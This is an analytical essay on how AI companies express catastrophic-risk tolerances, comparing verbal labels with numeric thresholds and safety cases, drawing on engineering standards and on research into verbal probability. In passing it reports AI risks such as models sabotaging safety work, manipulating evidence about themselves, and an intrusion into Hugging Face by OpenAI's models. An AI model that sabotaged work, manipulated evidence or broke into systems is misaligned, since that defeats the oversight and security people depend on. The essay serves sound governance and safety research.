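Numeric probabilities can be combined to estimate the total risk from several releases, but labels are too imprecise for this. If "low" covers 0.01% to 1%, then 20 independent releases rated "low" could carry a combined risk of anything from 0.2% to 18%. Numbers also make it possible to derive a limit for each release from an acceptable total. A society that would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from all 20 could allow each release about 0.05%.

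The 9.5% figure assumes that the models' risks are independent. If all 20 models shared a flaw, so that either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did, there would be a 0.5% chance of 20 catastrophes and otherwise none. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 in both cases.

Models can also make each other more dangerous, so adding up their individual risks would miss part of the total. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns that several models could each stay below a catastrophic threshold but exceed it together. An attacker might combine models that are safe separately, or automation across many parts of society might do cumulative harm without any one system being responsible.

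Small risks are especially easy to lose track of when companies compare themselves with each other. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to that from competitors' models. But a baseline set by a rival's latest model rises with every release. If each new model were 20% riskier than the one before, ten releases would raise the risk about sixfold, while each company could truthfully report a small increase.

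The comparisons don't share a baseline either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that some developers compare their models with human performance and others use different reference points, so a regulator couldn't combine their results. A limit on absolute risk would avoid both problems, provided that someone added up the risk across companies.

### How far companies state a tolerance

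*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses how close companies come to SaferAI's method. It scored 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

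Every company scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). Meta did best because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave a severity figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for loss of control.

None of the 12 companies expressed a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion for defining severe harm in numbers, and Meta scored 10% for saying it hoped for better ways to quantify risks and benefits. No company described a process for choosing a tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it.

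SaferAI wrote both the method and the test, so low marks partly show that companies haven't adopted its preferred approach. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed what companies promise, not how well they keep those promises. At least one finding looks too harsh, that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, because xAI's framework capped the rate at which its models may answer restricted biology and chemistry questions. The absence of probabilities is a firmer result, since any reader of the frameworks can check it.

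The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later found much the same gap. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July. Its own expert panel graded the companies' safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades cover whole frameworks, so they don't show whether the companies had improved on risk tolerance. But the index found that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative", and it advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

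The evidence behind the grades shows that companies have become more willing to put figures on severity. Under Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts as large-scale harm, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the "scale and probability of harm". But Anthropic decides whether it is acceptable by reviewing risk tiers that describe capabilities in words. In April 2026 Meta added benchmark scores to its thresholds for cyberattacks, though it disclosed none for chemical and biological weapons.

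### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a harsher conclusion from the missing numbers. They argue that companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat all others as small enough to ignore. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but the views in the paper are their own.

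They would instead have companies estimate the total risk, including the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to notice that a model has it, or lacks adequate protection against it. Unlisted risks could easily be the largest part of the total. If five known routes to catastrophe carried a risk of 0.1% each and unknown routes carried 2% in total, perfect safeguards on all five known routes would remove only about a fifth of the total risk.

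Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example. Anthropic had called highly persuasive AI a potential risk but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to include it in its commitments. They would accept leaving persuasion out on the argument that its chance of causing a catastrophe was below some stated percentage. They reject poor understanding as a reason, because it should make the estimate more uncertain, and perhaps higher.

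The five documents they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and some of the gaps have since narrowed. Google has added manipulation to its framework, and Anthropic has promised to discuss the remaining risk in absolute terms. But companies still don't publish a total risk estimate that includes unknown dangers, which was another of their complaints.

"Unreasonable confidence" is harder to establish. A company might leave out a number because it has too little confidence in any figure, which is close to the Frontier Model Forum's explanation. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence at the current level of understanding, so they expect honest estimates to support their side. But their argument is stronger once a company releases a model, because the company has then acted as though the total risk was acceptable, however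 unsure it was.

### Disputes over the inputs

Someone who accepts the cost-loss rule can still object that nobody agrees on its inputs. The 0.2% threshold assumes that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The threshold would be 2% if the loss were $10 billion and 0.02% if it were $1 trillion. Under the rule, a company facing a 0.5% risk should therefore release the model if it estimates the loss at $10 billion, but delay it if it estimates the loss at $1 trillion.

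L also has to include deaths. Kasirzadeh asks whether the threshold for a catastrophe should be 10,000 deaths, 100,000 or more, and criticises the lack of rigorous justification for such figures. Choosing a threshold raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life, and a company might argue for a high figure to escape stricter rules. If the possible harm includes human extinction, some people will refuse to give L any finite value. The rule would then require a delay for any probability above zero, so it would not help in choosing between real options.

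C depends on who estimates it. A company may think mainly of lost sales, while a hospital may think of treatments that arrive later. A delay may also fail to remove the risk if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Anthropic gave a similar argument for dropping its commitment to pause. Someone who expects competitors to go ahead will set a much higher threshold for delay than someone who expects them to wait too.

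Experts may also disagree widely about p. If one says 0.01% and another says 1%, their estimates are as far apart as the two ends of the "low" band, and an average would look more precise than it is. Touzet and colleagues accept that numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. They would combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, an approach they find in other dangerous industries, but they note that the opacity of current AI models makes strong guarantees hard to give. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

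Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would dispute a company's numbers, and answer that this is "to some extent, the whole point". This answer is good but incomplete. Separate figures for p, C and L let people see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what matters, which a single label hides. The rule also shows which disagreements affect the decision. If the threshold for p is 0.2% and every expert's estimate is between 0.01% and 0.1%, they can all support the release without agreeing on a figure. If their estimates run from 0.05% to 0.8%, it's worth spending money to narrow the range.

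Better evidence won't settle arguments about L and the tolerance itself in the same way, so SaferAI wants democratic institutions to decide them. Lawmakers have so far put numbers on severity but not on probability. The definition of catastrophic risk that the Future of Life Institute cites from the California, New York and Illinois laws uses nearly the same severity figures as Anthropic's compliance framework, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

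## The case for levels defined by numbers, and for written safety arguments

A company can keep a label such as High and still use numbers to decide where High begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a way to do this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), before SaferAI published its own method. Like SaferAI, they consider a limit on risk more principled than a limit on capability, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine whether a model is released.

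### Using numbers to set the levels

Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the numbers earlier, when a company decides which capabilities to test for. The company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. Their example is a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. Assessors then trace how a model could lead to that damage and estimate how capable it would have to be before the risk passed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. They use the same analysis to work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. After that, the company mostly tests for the capability and acts on the result.

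Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company allows a model to add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a power grid. Assessors estimate that a model that can exploit known software flaws would add 0.2 points, one that can find new flaws in ordinary software 0.8 points, and one that can also break into hardened control systems 3 points. The company would set its threshold at the third capability, the only one that exceeds the limit. Once a model has that capability, safeguards must cut the added risk by at least two-thirds, to 1 point or less. The people who run the tests don't have to estimate the chance of an attack, because the assessors already did so when the company set the threshold.

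SaferAI gives the numeric risk limit more authority than Koessler and colleagues do. In SaferAI's method, the risk tolerance determines what the safeguards must achieve, and a company that can't achieve it has to pause. Koessler and colleagues would treat the risk threshold as one consideration among several when setting capability thresholds and deciding on a release, and would give it more weight as risk estimates improve.

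Koessler and colleagues expect a limit to be useful even in this weaker role. If a company writes down its limit before it sees a model's results, its staff will find it harder to talk themselves into accepting whatever they find. The company can also compare risks in biology and cybersecurity, and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. And because the limit concerns harm, the company can replace an outdated safeguard with a better one without rewriting its policy. But they warn that a company might underestimate risk on purpose to stay under its limit. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those choices.

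The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, sought a common standard at a 2025 meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), describes levels of expected harm, each with its own required response. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, the figures might be 85% and 95%. A company would classify each system repeatedly, from before its main training run until after release.

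Caputo and colleagues recommend numbers only where assessors can model the risk. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate, because organisations already report incidents and there is a record of attacks from before advanced AI. They also expect AI to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard flaws in strong ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones. But even in cybersecurity, crime records have gaps. An assessor relying on them would probably not have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models.

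For risks with very wide margins of error, the memo recommends scenarios, which are harmful events that assessors describe in advance. An event that happens in full marks the top level, and partial signs of it mark the lower levels. Where even this is impossible, companies would fall back on capability levels. Caputo and colleagues find loss of control hard to quantify, so it might keep levels much like today's. Scenarios are also less useful for a catastrophe that gives few partial signs before it happens.

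The memo is not independent support for the other proposals. Its 15 authors include Campos and Papadatos, who wrote SaferAI's framework, and Schuett, who wrote the GovAI proposal with Koessler and Anderljung.

### How engineers define their levels

Engineers have used levels defined by numbers for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often the equipment meant to prevent an accident, such as an emergency shutdown system, may fail.

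| Level | Equipment that acts rarely: chance of failing when needed | Equipment that acts often or continuously: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

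An engineer can choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the owner will accept one explosion every 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 3. The engineer starts with a limit on harm, and the supplier receives a label with a definite meaning. Koessler and colleagues want something similar for AI.

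Aviation regulators attach numbers to words. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Koessler and colleagues cite American guidance from 1988 that defines the term as no more than one in a billion per flight hour. European regulators also define "extremely remote" as between one in a billion and one in 10 million, and "remote" as between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. These definitions help only readers who know and remember them, but they at least let a manufacturer and a regulator check the same figure.

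The one-in-a-billion figure came partly from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once every million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one every 10 million hours. Regulators arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each fault to cause one serious accident every billion flight hours.

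### What AI developers lack

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead estimate such low failure rates by testing parts, counting the failures and calculating how they combine. If two independent controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit of once in a billion. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. Engineers therefore need data on shared causes as well as on single parts.

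AI developers have no equivalent data. A language model doesn't consist of standard parts with known failure rates, and developers often replace a model within months, before it has much of a track record. Developers can measure how often a filter lets a forbidden request through, but unlike a valve's failure rate, this figure changes as attackers look for gaps.

Even in these older industries, engineers rarely put a failure rate on software. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and testing it thousands of times won't reveal how many remain. Under IEC 61508, developers therefore follow recommended design and testing methods, which become stricter at higher SILs, instead of showing that their code meets a numeric failure rate. Aviation regulators take a similar approach. An AI model has more in common with software than with a valve, so these industries' tables are a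 weaker precedent for numeric AI levels than they appear.

Numeric bands also can't be more accurate than the estimates that companies sort into them. Suppose a company set its boundaries at 0.01% and 0.1% a year, making the middle band as wide as one of the SILs. Its assessors estimate a model's risk at 0.05% but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.5%, so the model could belong in any of the three levels. If the company published only the middle label, readers wouldn't know how uncertain the estimate was.

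Setting capability thresholds in advance doesn't avoid the problem. In the power grid example, if a model that can find new flaws in ordinary software actually adds 4 percentage points, not 0.8, the company will release such models without the extra safeguards until someone corrects the estimate. Having the mistake in one place helps somewhat, because outsiders can challenge the 0.8 directly if the company publishes its reasoning.

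Anthropic's early policy shows how hard it is to choose even a modest number. It called for a sixfold buffer in testing so that the company would notice a dangerous capability before a model fully had it. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. The same update replaced tests set in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

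### Why Anthropic stopped defining new levels

Anthropic has since moved further towards written arguments. Its first policy, in 2023, linked sets of safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, and Anthropic hoped to fill them in as it learned more about models at those levels. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

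A model might be very good at AI research but poor at biology. If a company used one set of levels for all risks, it would have to strengthen every protection when only one ability had advanced, or wait until all of them had. This is a good objection to using one set of levels, but it is less of a problem for OpenAI, which sets separate thresholds for each area.

Anthropic gave broader reasons when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models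 were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 even though the evidence was unclear, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. The levels therefore worked as an internal rule, but they worked less well as a public warning because the company could not tell others with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

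Anthropic also expected the safeguards for later levels to be very hard to provide alone. It cites RAND's judgment that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5 but thought this would defeat their purpose. For future models, it now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and asks what a developer should have to show.

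The developer has to show more as models improve. For known chemical and biological weapons, the safety argument mainly covers individuals and small teams. For new weapons, it must also cover well-resourced groups. At the threshold for automated AI research, it must also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic has therefore kept its capability thresholds, but it now recommends a safety argument when a model crosses one, instead of requiring a list of protections.

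### What outsiders made of the change

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they came to see the change more positively. They worried most about the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause, which they expect to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention to the danger, and they don't think a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending the release would do the same. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

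Williams and Freund argue, however, that Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let the company lower its protections if competitors did not match them. Using that exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They note that the company did not reduce its existing protections, and welcome the new Risk Reports because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company went ahead.

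Their comparison complicates the idea that Anthropic replaced levels with arguments, because Anthropic gave up one of its firmest commitments to write a safety argument in the same update that made such arguments central to its policy. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for automated research, and even at that threshold Anthropic only recommends that developers make a strong argument. Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

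Williams and Freund also worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review. In most cases, though, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

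### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any such training on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes them harder to write rigorously than safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

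The guidelines are more specific about procedure, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team that trains a model has to explain how it will contain and monitor the model and keep its aims in line with its developers' intentions. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run.

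The separate vetoes could make approval considerably stricter. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. If each also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case, together they would block about 27% of sound cases. The real benefit is probably smaller, because colleagues who read the same document tend to miss the same things. The dissent report should help with this if its author is free to be blunt.

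OpenAI has kept some fixed rules alongside its safety arguments. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training stops automatically. If a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate a safety case, the company must start a plan to pause every training run that the flaw affects. With these rules, an executive doesn't have to weigh a long argument again during an emergency. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, also describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff and another before release.

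### Who decides that an argument is good enough

Safety cases in other industries depend on a clear description of the system and its use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, published by GovAI, recommends the method for AI, but the uses of a general-purpose model are difficult to define. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a safety engineer first decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin, then states the conditions in which people will use it. If the engineer draws the boundary too narrowly, the argument will miss some risks, and if too widely, the designer has to answer for things that nobody in the company controls.

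Engineers also usually focus on intended use, according to Long, a doctoral student who works among safety researchers at the University of York. AI companies must also consider deliberate misuse, and an AI agent with internet access may act on systems its developers have never heard of. Long concludes that it isn't yet clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three other York researchers, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, supports safety cases but finds significant limitations in how AI researchers have used them so far.

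Even when a safety argument is sound, someone still has to decide whether to proceed or stop, and people may apply different standards when they do. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's arguments, ideally under national laws with similar standards of evidence. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards organisations could review the arguments.

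British nuclear operators submit written safety cases, and the regulator compares their risk estimates with published limits. It treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors can still disagree about whether an operator's evidence supports its estimate, but they work from the same limits. Anthropic's "strong argument" has no such figure, so two reviewers could accept every fact in it and still reach opposite verdicts because one would tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other only 0.01%.

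## Do readers understand risk words in the same way?

Before two reviewers can disagree about how much risk to tolerate, they have to know how much risk the company thinks there is. Anthropic gives its latest view of misalignment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It assesses "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low" and refers readers to its August Risk Report for the reason, but gives no number for either term.

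Google uses a similar phrase in its rule for models at the stealth threshold. If Google judges that a model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous, the company doesn't have to show that its safeguards work. Google doesn't attach a percentage to "very unlikely". If it meant a 1% chance for each model, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of ten such models had the dangerous propensities. If it meant 10%, the chance would be about 65%.

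### Anthropic's changing verdicts

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic gave overall risk ratings for four threats. It rated sabotage by AI models and known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and new chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary table gives no numbers for these ratings. Just below it, the company wrote that "risks are low for each" of the four threats. "Low" is a step above "very low" in the table but includes "very low" in the sentence below, as it often does in everyday speech.

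The February report does quantify the harm from sabotage. Anthropic was most concerned with cases that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This is a proportional increase, like "significantly more likely" in the company's policy, so the absolute increase depends on the baseline likelihood.

In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low" but higher than for earlier models. Readers could not tell from this whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The correct term was "very low", but less than two months later the company changed its verdict to "low".

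Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that change as an increase in the estimated risk. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It said it had raised the designation one step because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

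A single word has to convey both how large a risk is and how sure the company is about it. With figures, Anthropic could have separated the two, for example by saying that its best estimate was still 0.1% but the plausible range had widened from 0.05–0.2% to 0.01–1%.

In the same report, Anthropic changed another rating from "very low" to "low", this time because it had found a gap in its safeguards. For 11 months, its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in February, and it now rates the weapons risk at that time as "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts that its staff read. The other rating changed because Anthropic had become less sure of its arguments. Since the wording changed in the same way both times,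 readers can't tell which change in risk was larger.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" after reading the same evidence. Mowshowitz and Anthropic may disagree about the danger, or they may use different words for a similar probability.

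Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic might not have been able to call the overall risk "very low". Anthropic supports its verdict partly by claiming that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". If the overall risk includes engineered misalignment, it can't be smaller than that part, so it must be at least "low" too. Anthropic could answer that its verdict covers only misalignment that arises by accident. If Anthropic had given numbers, a reader could have settled the matter by adding them up.

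Agreement on a risk word is just as hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, though it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had written that it would probably have disputed "very low" based on the February report's evidence alone. Later evidence about the model's limits made it less worried. METR and Anthropic now use the same word, but that doesn't show whether their estimates are close.

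Anthropic has openly given one reason for leaving out a number. In a passage on automated research that Mowshowitz reproduces, it says "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A divided group may be able to agree only on a risk word, but readers may then mistake that word for a shared estimate.

### From "serious possibility" to "very unlikely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, what the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

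Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The poll was small and informal, but all the respondents were specialists, and they had approved the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the risk.

Kent proposed a table that would tie a few phrases to numbers. Several organisations have since adopted such a scale, including the American intelligence agencies, the European Food Safety Authority and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The phrase in Google's rule means different things on these three scales.

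| Scale | "Very unlikely" | Lowest term on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0–10% | "Exceptionally unlikely": 0–1% |
| American intelligence agencies | 5–20% | "Almost no chance": 1–5% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 5–10% | "Almost impossible": 0–1% |

An American intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". A careful reader from either field could still take the wrong figure from Google's framework, since Google may have meant a far smaller probability than either field would assume.

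Small differences in how readers interpret risk words also multiply when an argument has several steps. Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, so mitigation has a 40% chance of failing. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 20%, the chance that such misalignment exists and mitigation would fail is 8%. If another takes it to mean 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%. Both readers accept the argument, but their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

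### Does a table of meanings help?

The largest test of the IPCC's scale suggests that publishing a table isn't enough to make readers understand its phrases as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. Some could consult the IPCC's table, while others saw the numeric range next to the phrase in the sentence.

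People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as less likely than its definition and "very unlikely" as more likely. Including the numerical range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meanings. The pattern was similar across the countries and languages, so a poor translation or a badly informed public in one country is unlikely to explain the misunderstanding.

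*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared more ways of showing readers the numbers. Its 924 online participants read statements that used the American intelligence scale. One group saw the ranges in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth had no guidance.

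Only the brackets made much difference. On average, 66% of interpretations in the brackets group matched the official scale, compared with 32% in the group without guidance. A company that defined "low" in an appendix would probably get results closer to those of the click or mouse-over groups, because most people won't look up a word they think they already know.

These experiments somewhat favour numbers, because someone who has just read "5–20%" can give a matching answer by copying it, without understanding the risk any better. Even so, about a third of the answers in the bracket group didn't match, which suggests that adding a range in brackets doesn't reliably get readers to interpret a risk word as intended.

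In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both to test whether words add anything to numbers. Readers who saw numbers, with or without words, agreed more closely with the intended meaning than those who saw only words, and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Readers who saw both did no better than those who saw numbers alone.

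A company that wants readers to know its estimate therefore doesn't need the label. The label may still be useful for other purposes, such as triggering a safeguard. In that case, the company can write "low (0.01–0.1% a year)" without losing information, provided that the range reflects what it believes and is not just the closest preset range.

Most participants in these studies were members of the public. Close readers of a Risk Report are more likely to be regulators, researchers and journalists, who might look up a definition or know how a company usually uses a term. Kent's colleagues had those advantages and still disagreed widely. Expertise also can't help much when there is no definition to look up.

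### How severity changes a word

People interpret a likelihood word according to the event it describes. "A small chance of rain" and "a small chance of an earthquake" suggest different probabilities because people know that rain is more common. Severe events also tend to be rare, which makes it hard to measure the effect of severity alone. *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness* (Fischer and Jungermann, 1996) found that people gave a lower number to "rarely" when the side effect of a medicine was blindness than when it was a headache.

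In three experiments reported in *Communicating environmental risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) changed how bad an outcome would be without changing how common readers would expect it to be. Readers took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe.

This might lead readers to overestimate the probability of an "unlikely" AI catastrophe, since few outcomes are worse. But many readers think of such a catastrophe as extremely rare or even impossible, which would lower their estimates, as with blindness. Readers will weigh severity and rarity differently, so the experiments give a reason to expect estimates to vary more for AI catastrophes than for everyday events. They don't show whether the average estimate would be higher or lower.

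The effect also makes it harder to compare risks within one document. A company might write that a model is "unlikely" to cheat on a test and "unlikely" to sabotage safety research. Even if its staff mean 10% both times, readers may infer two different probabilities.

### "Unlikely" and "a chance"

An event with a 10% probability can accurately be described as "unlikely" or as having "a chance" of happening. People usually follow "it is unlikely" with reasons why the event won't happen, and "there is a chance" with reasons why it might. Psychologists call this property of the phrases directionality.

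In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) found that two phrases can convey roughly the same probability but lead people to give different advice. They asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People translate both phrases into a probability of about 30%, but about nine in ten recommended the treatment after reading the first phrase and only about a third did after reading the second.

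Participants were therefore reacting to something besides the probability. They may have taken the choice of phrase as a hint about what the speaker recommended. This is often reasonable in conversation, but the hint is less reliable when the speaker is a company with a product to release.

AI companies use some phrases that emphasise safety and others that emphasise danger, and sometimes combine them. Anthropic's February report, for example, uses the phrase "very low but not negligible". A defender of the company can quote "very low", and a critic can quote "not negligible". "About 0.1%" is harder to quote selectively, though a writer can still slant it with "only 0.1%" or "as much as 0.1%".

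Google's rule is framed around safety, because assessors have to find that a model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities. Google could instead have written that it would not accept the risk if there was "a real chance" that the model had them. Both versions might describe the same limit, but they could lead an assessor to look first for different evidence. This effect is only plausible, because Teigen and Brun tested advice about a headache, not release decisions.

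### Softening bad news

A doctor who says a patient will "possibly" lose their hearing may be unsure, or may be trying to break the news gently. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness, or from insomnia. People thought deafness was more probable than insomnia, even though the doctor had used the same word for both. Those who believed the doctor was being tactful gave higher estimates.

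This is another possible explanation for the severity effect, since speakers have more reason to soften worse news. The experiment measured what listeners expected, so it doesn't show how often doctors or companies choose milder words.

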